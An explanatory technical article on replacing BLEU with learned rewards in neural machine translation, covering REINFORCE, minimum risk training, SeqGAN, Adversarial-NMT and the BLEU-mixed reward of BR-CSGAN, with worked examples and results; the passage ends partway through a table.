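# Learning translation rewards with a generator and a discriminator, as an alternative to BLEU

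## What is BLEU, and why was another training signal wanted?

Since Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002, developers of machine translation systems have mostly used it to measure their progress. BLEU scores a computer's translation by the word sequences it shares with a human translation of the same sentence, called the reference. It was first used to compare systems, but researchers soon began training systems to raise their BLEU scores as well. From 2017, researchers tried to replace BLEU with a learned score. They trained a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish human translations from machine ones, and rewarded the translation model, or generator, for output that the discriminator classified as human. Later work learned the score from people's ratings of translations instead.

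Over the past decade, as Stap (2025) recounts in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, the field moved from statistical methods to neural networks and then to large language models. The learned reward dates from the neural period. In neural machine translation (NMT) a single network takes in the source sentence $x$ and produces the translation $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens produced so far. The product of these is the probability of the whole translation, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters:

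$$P(y \mid x;\theta) = \prod_{n} P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1};\theta)$$

### Maximum likelihood training

Maximum likelihood training is the standard way to set the network's parameters. The network receives a source sentence and the first few tokens of its reference translation, and training raises the probability of the next reference token. This repeats for every position in every sentence of a corpus with millions of sentence pairs. The method is stable and takes relatively little compute, and every NMT system in this section starts from it.

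Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, made two complaints about it. One is exposure bias. During training the network always continues a correct human prefix, but in use it has to continue its own output. A wrong word can put it in a position that no training example covered, which makes further errors more likely. One obvious fix is to feed the network some of its own words during training and keep the reference as the target, but the two may no longer line up word for word. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice.

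The other complaint is that maximum likelihood training scores one token at a time, while people care about the whole sentence. Any token that differs from the reference counts as a miss, whether it is a good synonym or nonsense. Researchers in the field already used BLEU to evaluate finished translations, so it was natural to consider training on BLEU as well.

### How BLEU works

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. This is the n-gram precision $p_n$. The counts are clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in a reference, so an output of "the the the the" cannot score four hits against a sentence with one "the". The four precisions then go into a geometric mean, and a brevity penalty multiplies the result:

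$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac14 \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c \le r\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. The penalty is there because precision alone favours short output. Without it, a system could score well by printing only the few words most likely to match. Scores run from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply them by 100.

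Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test set, pooling the counts over all its sentences. Training needs a score for a single sentence, but because BLEU uses a geometric mean, a sentence with no matching 4-gram scores zero even if it is otherwise good. The usual remedy is smoothing. BLEU+1, a smoothed version from Chin-Yew Lin and Franz Josef Och (2004), adds 1 to both the matched count and the total count for every $n$ above 1. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), for instance, describes a system trained to minimise one minus this smoothed score.

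Suppose the reference translation is "The minister will not resign this week." One system outputs "The minister will now resign this week." Another outputs "The minister is staying in office this week." With the full stop counted as a token, their BLEU scores are as follows.

| Output | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU | BLEU+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| … will now resign this week. | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
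| … is staying in office this week. | 5/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Neither output is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty does not apply. The translation that announces a resignation scores 0.50, while the faithful one scores 0 without smoothing and 0.31 with it. A second reference containing "staying in office" would fix this case. BLEU allows several references, but training corpora usually have only one per sentence.

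### Training on a score without a gradient

Maximum likelihood training can use gradients to find the direction of improvement because a small change in a parameter slightly changes a token's probability. BLEU doesn't provide a useful gradient. It depends on the words of the finished output, and the parameters affect it only through the choice of those words. A small change in a parameter almost always leaves the most probable token at every step the same, so the score doesn't change and its derivative is zero. When a larger change replaces one word with another, the score jumps.

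REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this by working with the average score over everything the model might output. Write $r(y)$ for the reward of a translation $y$, for example its smoothed BLEU. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y P(y \mid x;\theta)\, r(y)$$

and it varies smoothly with $\theta$, because the probabilities do. The reward itself does not contain $\theta$, so the gradient falls only on $P$. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

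$$\nabla J = \sum_y P(y \mid x;\theta)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log P(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

That last expression is an average over the model's own translations, and sampling can estimate it. With one sample $y$ and a step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r(y)\,\nabla \log P(y \mid x;\theta)$$

This is a step of maximum likelihood training, except that the model's own sample replaces the reference and the reward sets the size of the step. Because the model trains on its own output, the method also addresses exposure bias. The derivation doesn't require knowing how $r$ is computed. As Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, human feedback could be used in place of BLEU. The output of another neural network could be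 used too.

BLEU is never negative, so the plain update raises the probability of every translation it samples, good or bad, by varying amounts. The solution is to subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected reward, and use $r(y) - b$ in the update. This raises the probability of samples that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Provided $b$ does not depend on the sampled translation, the average gradient stays the same, because $\sum_y P\,\nabla \log P = \nabla \sum_y P = \nabla 1 = 0$. The baseline can, however, reduce the gradient's noise, which is severe when one sample is used to estimate a sum over a huge number of possible translations. Ranzato and colleagues predicted the baseline from the network's internal state with a small linear model. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used a running average of past rewards, and in their test of adapting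 a German–English model to a new kind of text, the baseline raised the result from 22.6 to 24.5 BLEU.

The two invented sentences about the minister have an average smoothed score of 0.45. Subtracting this baseline gives the sentence that reverses the meaning a net reward of +0.14 and the faithful one −0.14, so training would make the false translation more likely and the faithful one less likely.

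Minimum risk training (MRT) is a close relative. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, took it over from statistical translation. Instead of one sample per source sentence it uses a set $S$ of them, to which Shen and colleagues also add the reference. Within that set the model's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x;\theta)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P(y' \mid x;\theta)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y)$$

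The loss $\Delta(y)$ is negative smoothed BLEU, and the exponent $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ is concentrated on already probable translations. Training lowers the risk by moving probability towards candidates with lower loss. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the worst candidate has the highest probability and the risk is −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

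Differentiating the risk gives $\alpha \sum_{y\in S} Q(y)\,[\Delta(y) - \bar\Delta]\,\nabla \log P(y \mid x;\theta)$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average loss under $Q$. This average acts as a built-in baseline, so MRT compares each candidate with the others for the same sentence. The drawbacks are a slightly biased gradient and more computation. Shen and colleagues used 100 samples per sentence, while the 2016 system that trained on BLEU+1 used only 20. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.005 worked well, but 0.1 sharply lowered BLEU.

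### The first systems trained on BLEU

The first neural systems to train directly on BLEU date from 2015 and 2016. Ranzato and colleagues found that REINFORCE did not work when the model started from random weights, because with a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, such a model almost never produces a translation that receives any reward. Their algorithm, MIXER, begins with ordinary maximum likelihood training. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence, and extends it backwards in stages to the whole sentence. MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on about 153,000 German–English sentence pairs from subtitles of talks.

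BLEU as a reward may account for less of that gain than it seems. In the same experiment, the simpler repair for exposure bias (the one that can produce "walk walk") reached 20.12 without using BLEU in training. In the team's summarisation experiments, training on ROUGE, another overlap metric, made BLEU scores worse. The model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, against 8.16 for plain maximum likelihood and 9.32 for a model trained on BLEU.

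Shen and colleagues reported the largest gains. MRT beat maximum likelihood by up to 7.20 BLEU on Chinese–English test sets, by 1.42 on English–French and by 1.57 on English–German. They suggest that the number of references may explain part of the difference, since the Chinese–English sets had four per sentence and the other two had one. They also had two people compare the two systems' translations of 100 sentences without knowing which was which, a check that many later papers skipped. The evaluators preferred the MRT version about 54% of the time and the maximum likelihood version about 23%, and the rest were ties. In this small sample, and from the weak starting point of 2015, training on BLEU did produce translations that people liked better.

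In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) addressed a weakness of REINFORCE, which gives every word in a translation the same credit for the final score. They trained a second network, the critic, with access to the reference, to predict the value of each token as the translation model produced it. This too improved German–English translation, but the critic still learned to predict BLEU.

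### Does BLEU agree with human judges?

Everything above assumes that a higher BLEU score means a better translation. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn questioned this before NMT existed, arguing in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that a higher score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

They argue that it is not sufficient by counting the reorderings of a translation that get a similar BLEU score. BLEU takes account of word order only through matching n-grams. If a translation is cut wherever two neighbouring words do not form a matching pair, the pieces can be shuffled without losing any match. An output of $k$ tokens with $b$ matching pairs allows $(k-b)!$ such orderings. For one real 18-token output with 10 matching pairs, that makes $8! = 40{,}320$ versions with a similar score, including one that begins "which will he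 was, when taken". For some sentences the number exceeds $10^{73}$. No system would produce most of these orderings, but a score that cannot separate them is a crude guide for a training procedure that can move toward any output that scores well.

Their evidence that a higher BLEU score is not necessary for better translation came from actual evaluations. In the 2005 exercise run by NIST, the American standards agency, human judges ranked one Arabic–English entry first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. Across the seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variance in the judges' ratings of adequacy, which is how much of the reference's meaning the translation carried. Without that entry, the figure was 87%. English speakers had produced the entry by choosing among machine translations of phrases and editing the result, whereas the other six came from statistical systems of one type, all trained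 on the same data. In a second test, BLEU vastly underrated Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, relative to statistical competitors.

BLEU ranked similar systems well but dissimilar ones badly. Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered tuning a system's parameters one of BLEU's proper uses, as long as no one had proposed a better metric.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests metrics against fresh human ratings, and in 2025 BLEU did better than its reputation would suggest. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics on 14 language pairs with reference translations. BLEU's average agreement with the raters was 0.657, compared with 0.624 for COMET-22, a neural metric trained on human ratings, and 0.698 for the best entry. The organisers were surprised that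 such simple metrics did so well, since trained metrics had done better in recent years. They could not fully explain the result, though the 2025 texts were harder and longer than before and covered a wider range of languages.

For training, BLEU's average score matters less than its score at ranking translations of the same passage, which was 0.543, compared with 0.770 at ranking whole systems. The organisers included a control metric that receives only the translation, without the source or reference, and so cannot check the meaning. It scored 0.494 on the passage-level task. By this measure, comparing the output with a human translation made BLEU's score about 0.05 higher. Hardly any metric did much better than BLEU that year, and the best passage-level score was 0.558.

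A year later, a gap had opened on single passages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from Tencent, reprints results from the 2026 edition, which used a different passage-level measure. A variant of BLEU that counts pieces of words scored 0.885 at ranking systems, close to the 0.924 of the top official entry, a large language model that judges translations without a reference. On single passages, the BLEU variant scored 0.566 and the judge scored 0.736. COMET-22 scored 0.610, much closer to the BLEU variant than to the judge.

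Literary text is even harder to score automatically. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) evaluates eight models on material from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. BLEU's ranking of the models had almost no correlation with the human ranking (below 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement). For single samples, all four metrics in the study correlated extremely weakly with human scores.

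### What a better signal would have to do

Each sampled translation gets its own reward, so a replacement for BLEU would have to score single sentences accurately, which is where BLEU is weakest. If the reference has "will not resign", it would have to give credit to "is staying in office" but not to "will now resign". It would also need to distinguish poor samples from slightly better ones, because a reward of zero for nearly everything the model produces gives REINFORCE almost no training signal. The reward would not need to be differentiable, since REINFORCE doesn't use its gradient.

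The hardest requirement is that the score stay accurate while a translation model trains to raise it, which agreement with people on a fixed test set does not guarantee. Some of the translation systems in the 2025 evaluation had been optimised towards automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's did not change.

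## How does a discriminator become the reward for a translation model?

Well before neural translation, researchers were scoring translations by how human they looked. Corston-Oliver, Gamon and Brockett (2001) observed in *A machine learning approach to the automatic evaluation of machine translation* that people can easily tell a machine's sentence from a translator's. If a classifier could learn to do the same, its success rate would measure how far a system's output still was from human translation. Nobody would have to rate translations, because the developers already know which sentences came from the machine.

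Corston-Oliver and two colleagues at Microsoft took 100,000 Spanish–English sentence pairs from software manuals and help pages. Microsoft's own system translated the Spanish sentences, which gave them 100,000 machine translations to mix with the 100,000 human English sentences. For each English sentence, a program computed 46 features, such as how predictable its words were, how its phrases branched and how many pronouns it had. A decision tree, which sorts examples through a series of questions about their features, then correctly labelled 82.89% of unseen sentences as human or machine, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers expected that figure to fall as translation systems improved. They also suggested using the classifier to choose among several candidate translations, which is close to using it as a reward. But the classifier received only the English sentence, so it could judge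 fluency but not whether the translation matched the meaning of the Spanish.

In *A Learning Approach to Improving Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, Kulesza and Shieber (2004) turned the yes-or-no answer into a score. They used a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes of examples, and scored each translation by how far it fell on the human side of the boundary. The features were n-gram precisions like BLEU's, length ratios and two word error rates, all computed by comparing the translation with three human references. The classifier was right only 64.4% of the time, but its scores on 633 Chinese–English translations had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings, compared with 0.25 for BLEU and 0.46 for a second human judge.

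They preferred this to learning from ratings because rated translations become outdated as later systems make different mistakes. Human translations of a corpus stay usable, and a developer can retrain the classifier on any new system's output without paying raters. But the scale changes with every retraining, so the scores, as Kulesza and Shieber put it, "hold little absolute meaning".

Albrecht and Hwa (2007), in *A Re-examination of Machine Learning Approaches for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, objected that a more accurate classifier isn't necessarily a better metric. Kulesza and Shieber had found that accuracy and agreement with people rose together across the settings they tried, but those settings clustered around the best one. When Albrecht and Hwa sampled more widely, classifiers with about 80% accuracy had correlations with human ratings from 0.25 to 0.35. In another test, a classifier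 with 53 features got nearly 90% of its labels right and had a correlation of 0.36, while one with only nine features had a correlation of 0.42. They also trained a classifier and a model of the human ratings on the same 2003 data and tested both on three other sets of translations. On all three, the ratings model agreed with people better than BLEU did, and the classifier agreed with them less well than BLEU. The best clues to whether a person or a machine wrote a sentence may be things that readers don't care about, and a translation model trained to fool a classifier will change whatever the classifier relies on.

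### From images to text

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) made such a classifier part of training. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator turns random noise into an image, for example, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training alternates between updating the discriminator for one or more steps to tell real images from generated ones, and updating the generator for one step to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

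An image consists of continuous numbers, so the discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly to make the image look more real, and backpropagation carries that information to the generator's parameters. Text can't be changed slightly because words are discrete. If the generator has written "now", the gradient may point towards "not", but there is no word a small step in that direction.

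*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) got around this with REINFORCE, as earlier researchers had done for BLEU, and used the discriminator's probability as the reward. The discriminator can score only finished sequences, so to give each token its own credit, SeqGAN stops at that token, has the generator finish the sequence several times, and averages the discriminator's scores. The discriminator then trains on a fresh batch of generated sequences, and the cycle repeats.

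Yu and colleagues compared this reward directly with BLEU. They used a neural network with random weights to generate the "real" data, so they could calculate exactly how probable any generated sequence was under the true distribution. They scored each model by the average negative log-probability of its sequences, where lower is better. Maximum likelihood training reached 9.038, REINFORCE with a BLEU reward 8.946 and SeqGAN 8.736. This result has limited relevance to translation because the sequences had no source sentence, so BLEU had to compare them with the training data in general instead of with a reference for the same input. A generator can also score well on this measure by repeating a few safe sequences. In a second experiment, 70 experts on Chinese poetry read 20 poems from each source and judged 54% of SeqGAN's to be human work, compared with 42% of those from maximum likelihood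 training and 60% of the real ones.

When the generator took many steps for each update of the discriminator, the discriminator fell behind and its reward became misleading. A discriminator that learns too fast also causes problems. In *Improvement in Machine Translation with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Ahn, Madhu and Nguyen (2021) built a small GAN to rewrite awkward machine-translated English. Their discriminator improved so quickly at the start that the generator could make no progress, so they had to train the generator for two rounds for each round of discriminator training. Even then, most of the output copied the input, and giving the discriminator more weight produced seemingly random words.

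### Adversarial-NMT, step by step

Wu, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Neural Machine Translation*, brought the method to translation and named their system Adversarial-NMT. The generator was a standard NMT model of the time, built on a recurrent network. The discriminator, which they call the adversary, takes a source sentence $x$ together with a translation $y$ and outputs $D(x,y)$, the probability that $y$ is the human translation of $x$. Training pulls one quantity in opposite directions:

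$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim P(\cdot \mid x;\theta)}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,y')\big)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $y$ is a human translation from the corpus and $y'$ is a translation produced by the generator. The discriminator raises the total by giving human translations a $D$ near 1 and generated ones a $D$ near 0. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing translations with a high $D$.

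The discriminator is a convolutional network, a design best known from image recognition. Its input is a grid with source words along one side and target words along the other. Each cell holds the embeddings of its two words (the lists of numbers that represent them), joined end to end. Filters pass over the grid in 3×3 windows, comparing three neighbouring source words with three neighbouring target words at a time. Pooling then keeps the highest value in each 2×2 block. A second layer of convolution and pooling covers longer stretches of both sentences, and a small final network turns the result into a probability.

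BLEU scores a sampled translation against its reference, while this discriminator scores it against the source. In principle, the discriminator could learn that "will now resign" is a poor match for a source sentence that contains a negation.

One round of training has four steps:

1. The generator samples a translation $y'$ of a source sentence $x$.
2. The discriminator computes $D(x,y')$, which gives the reward $r(y') = -\log(1-D(x,y'))$.
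3. REINFORCE changes the generator's parameters by $\eta\,(r(y')-b)\,\nabla\log P(y'\mid x;\theta)$.
4. The discriminator trains on human translations with the label 1 and on the generator's translations with the label 0.

The reward is the generator's part of the objective with the sign reversed. It is 0 when $D$ is 0 and about 0.69 when $D$ is 0.5, and it grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1. For the baseline $b$, Wu and colleagues used a moving average of past rewards. They sampled one translation per source sentence and gave all its words the same reward. SeqGAN's method of finishing partial sequences would have given each word its own reward, but they found it far too slow with a translation model's large vocabulary.

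Before adversarial training begins, the generator is fully trained by maximum likelihood, and the discriminator is trained on the generator's output. During adversarial training, a random half of the mini-batches (the small groups of sentences behind each update) still train the generator by maximum likelihood on human reference translations, so the discriminator guides only about half of the generator's updates. Including these mini-batches made training much more stable. Wu and colleagues suspect that they steady the model against the noise of a gradient estimated from one sample.

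On English–French, a generator learning rate of 0.02 gave fast and stable progress, while 0.002 was slow and 0.2 was unstable. Changing the discriminator's learning rate made little difference.

To save time, Wu and colleagues departed from the objective above by taking the discriminator's machine examples from beam search, which looks for the generator's most probable translation. But they gave rewards to translations sampled at random, which tend to be worse and more varied, so the discriminator was scoring somewhat different output from what it had trained on.

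### Is the reward easier to optimise than BLEU?

Wu and colleagues argue that the discriminator is a better reward than BLEU for two reasons. First, it evaluates the whole sentence pair, which provides richer information than n-gram matches. This should make the objective smoother, since BLEU can change sharply when a translation differs by a word or a phrase, as it did for the minister who "is staying in office". Second, the discriminator improves along with the generator, so its standard adapts to what the generator can currently do, while BLEU's stays fixed.

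With REINFORCE, though, a smooth reward helps only if it separates better samples from worse ones. When the discriminator can easily tell the generator's output from human translations, the rewards are almost the same. For example, two samples with a $D$ of 0.01 and 0.02 get rewards of 0.010 and 0.020. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed this problem in 2014 and suggested training the generator on $\log D$ instead, which would put those two samples 0.69 apart. Wu and colleagues kept the original form. Starting from a competent translation model presumably helped, since its output was harder to tell from human work.

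The SeqGAN experiments had already shown that a discriminator can adapt too slowly and mislead the generator. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) kept BLEU, a fixed score, in the reward alongside the discriminator.

An example from the German–English experiment shows the reward at work. A speaker says that something is, "soweit es mich betrifft" (as far as I'm concerned), what the world needs now. Before adversarial training the model produced "as far as it 's in time, what the world needs now", and $D$ was 0.14. After it, the model produced "as far as it is to be something that the world needs now", with a $D$ of 0.67. The two rewards are

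$$-\log(1-0.14) \approx 0.15 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log(1-0.67) \approx 1.11$$

If the baseline is anywhere between their rewards, training makes the second version more likely and the first less likely. But the second version is still wrong, because it leaves out the speaker and its clause about what the world needs no longer makes sense. Human readers might prefer it because its start is closer to the German or its grammar is smoother. Using BLEU instead wouldn't have fixed this, since the second version also has the higher sentence BLEU score, 50.28 compared with 27.26.

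### What would a perfect discriminator reward?

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the best possible discriminator for a given generator, and their argument carries over to translation. Take one source sentence. Let $p_{\text{human}}(y)$ be the probability that a human translator would write $y$, and $p_{\text{model}}(y)$ the probability that the generator produces it. Each possible translation then contributes

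$$p_{\text{human}}(y)\,\log D(y) + p_{\text{model}}(y)\,\log\big(1-D(y)\big)$$

to the discriminator's objective. The derivative with respect to $D(y)$ is zero where $p_{\text{human}}/D = p_{\text{model}}/(1-D)$, which gives

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

Putting this into the reward of Adversarial-NMT yields

$$-\log\big(1-D^*(y)\big) = -\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)} = \log\left(1+\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{model}}(y)}\right)$$

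So the reward depends only on how often a person would write this translation relative to how often the model does. If the discriminator in the German example were perfect, a $D$ of 0.67 would mean that people write that sentence about twice as often as the model does, and a $D$ of 0.14 would mean that they write the other one about a sixth as often.

The minister's sentence shows how the ratio works. The probabilities in this table are invented.

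| Translation | $p_{\text{human}}$ | $p_{\text{model}}$ | $D^*$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister will not resign this week. | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| The minister is staying in office this week. | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| The minister will now resign this week. | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The false translation gets almost no reward and the faithful paraphrase gets the most, which reverses BLEU's ranking of the two, as researchers wanted from a learned reward. But the most common human translation gets less than a third of the paraphrase's reward, although it is just as good, because the model already produces it too often. The reward measures likeness to human text relative to the current model's output, so it can differ a lot between two equally good translations.

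That is also why the discriminator has to keep training. If it stayed as it is in the table, the generator could maximise its reward by producing the paraphrase every time. People would then write this sentence a tenth as often as the model does, so a retrained discriminator would lower the paraphrase's reward to $\log 1.1$, or about 0.10. Other translations would now have higher rewards, and training would push the generator back towards them. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained for too long without an update to the discriminator can collapse onto too few outputs.

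The process can come to rest when $p_{\text{model}}$ equals $p_{\text{human}}$ for every translation. $D^*$ is then 0.5 everywhere and every translation earns $\log 2$, about 0.69. The baseline settles at the same value, so the net reward is zero and REINFORCE has nothing left to change, apart from noise. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no other generator does as well. With the perfect discriminator in place, the objective becomes

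$$-\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}\big(p_{\text{human}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\big)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. A generator that reached this point would translate as accurately as people do, errors included, because its translations would have the same distribution as theirs for every source sentence.

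Real training has no such discriminator. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that with a weaker discriminator, the objective is only a lower bound on the expression above, so lowering it does not necessarily lower that expression. The generator can make steady progress on its objective without getting any closer to human translation.

With a single reference per sentence, a translation corpus can't show how often translators would write "is staying in office". The discriminator has to estimate this from what human translations have in common across the corpus. If it memorised the references instead, it would give every other translation of those sentences, good or bad, a reward near zero.

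### A reward that leaves no metric behind

The trained discriminator can't replace BLEU for evaluating other systems, because its reward depends on a ratio with the translation model in the denominator, and that model changes during training. The same translation can receive a reward of 1.79 early in training and 0.69 at the end. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator gives every translation 0.5 and can't rank them. Kulesza and Shieber's remark about absolute meaning applies even more strongly here, since their classifier changed only when a developer retrained it.

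Researchers in robotics and control had met the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert seems to be pursuing from the expert's behaviour. Translation can be described in the same terms, with the human translator as the expert, the source sentence plus the words produced so far as the situation, and the next word as the action. Maximum likelihood training then corresponds to behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each situation and suffers from the same exposure bias.

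*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed that when a model is trained on a reward inferred from an expert, with no constraint on that reward, it ends up matching how often the expert meets each situation and takes each action in it. Ho and Ermon then pursued this match directly by training the model against a discriminator, which beat earlier methods by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks. Adversarial-NMT works in much the same way, with words as actions. However, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere by the end of training is useless as a reward for anything else.

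A different discriminator could avoid this. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, wrote the generator's own probability into it:

$$D(y) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(y)} + p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

Training adjusts only the score $s$. The best possible $s(y)$ is $\log p_{\text{human}}(y)$ for any generator, so the score keeps its meaning as the generator changes. NMT models already compute $p_{\text{model}}(y)$, so trying this in translation would take little extra computation, but getting it to work might be hard. When Fu and colleagues applied the formula to whole sequences of actions in control tasks, the estimates were so noisy that the models learned very poorly. Scoring single actions and restricting the form of $s$ worked much better. The score would also be an odd metric for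 translation, because it would give a correct translation a low value just for being unusual.

Since $p_{\text{model}}$ is available, one could skip the discriminator and maximise likelihood, as Finn and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that adversarial training can still help when the model is too limited to fit the data. Maximum likelihood forces such a model to put some probability on everything people write, so it also puts probability on nonsense. Adversarial training tends to give up some variety to keep the output plausible. That is often reasonable for translation, since a user usually wants one good sentence.

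The approach has since been used again to train large language models. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a judge trained alongside the language model using only reference answers. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a reward for verifiably correct answers with a discriminator's reward for closeness to human demonstrations.

### What Adversarial-NMT achieved

Wu and colleagues tested their system on English–French, with about 12 million sentence pairs, and on German–English, with the same 153,000 pairs of talk subtitles that Ranzato and colleagues used for MIXER. The table gives BLEU scores.

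| Training method | English–French | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 29.97 | 23.87 |
| MRT | 31.3 | 25.84 |
| Adversarial-NMT | 31.91 | 26.98 |
| Adversarial-NMT with unknown-word replacement | 34.78 | 27.94 |

Adversarial-NMT beat minimum risk training (MRT) by 0.61 BLEU on English–French and by 1.14 on German–English, and both differences were statistically significant. This is curious because MRT trains directly on BLEU, while the discriminator's reward doesn't include it. A separate step that fills in words missing from the model's vocabulary contributed much to the highest scores, in the last row. On English–French it added 2.87 points, far more than the margin over MRT.

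The gain over maximum likelihood is harder to determine because Wu and colleagues took the figures in the first row from other researchers' papers. Those figures don't show how much the generator improved after its own warm start. Some researchers later questioned whether learned rewards had caused gains like these.

The human evaluation is stronger evidence that the translations were better than MRT's. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, all native speakers of English or French, picked the better of the two systems' French translations for each of 500 randomly chosen English sentences. They chose Adversarial-NMT in 286, 310 and 295 cases, or 59.4% of the 1,500 judgements. Each worker's preference is more than three standard errors from an even split, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The workers had to pick a winner even when the translations were equally good, so the results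 don't show how large the improvement was. The workers also didn't say whether they preferred the translations for their accuracy or their fluency.

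## Why did some systems keep BLEU in the reward?

Adversarial-NMT took its whole reward from the discriminator. Yang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences were working on the same idea at the time, and an early version of their system from 2017 also used only the discriminator's reward. By the time they published it in 2018, they had added BLEU to the reward. They named the result BR-CSGAN, short for "BLEU reinforced conditional sequence generative adversarial net".

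Their paper opens by criticizing BLEU, because matching more n-grams does not guarantee a better sentence and a hand-written score can't cover everything that makes a translation good. They kept BLEU anyway because the discriminator changes during training, and they wanted a fixed, specific target alongside it to steer the generator towards high BLEU scores.

### The mixed reward

For a translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ with the reference $y^*$, BR-CSGAN's reward is

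$$r(y) = \lambda\,\big(D(x,y) - 0.5\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{BLEU}(y, y^*)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the translation, and 0.5 is its baseline. BLEU is a smoothed sentence-level score between 0 and 1, the same range as $D$, so the two can be added without rescaling. The weight $\lambda$ stays fixed during training.

The reward is purely adversarial when $\lambda$ is 1 and purely BLEU when $\lambda$ is 0. With BLEU alone, training raises the expected BLEU score. This is nearly minimum risk training (MRT), which minimises the negative expected score, and Yang and colleagues describe their method as a weighted combination of MRT and a plain GAN. However, MRT compares many samples for the same source sentence, while BR-CSGAN gives each sample its BLEU score with nothing subtracted. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*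 (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) also proves that MRT, unlike REINFORCE, does not strictly maximise the expected reward, because it rescales probabilities within its set of samples.

The sentence about the minister shows how mixing BLEU with $D$ can change the reward. In the table below, the values of $D$ come from the invented probabilities in the previous section, and the BLEU column uses BLEU+1.

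| Translation | $D$ | BLEU | Reward, $\lambda=0$ | Reward, $\lambda=1$ | Reward, $\lambda=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| … will not resign this week. | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| … is staying in office this week. | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
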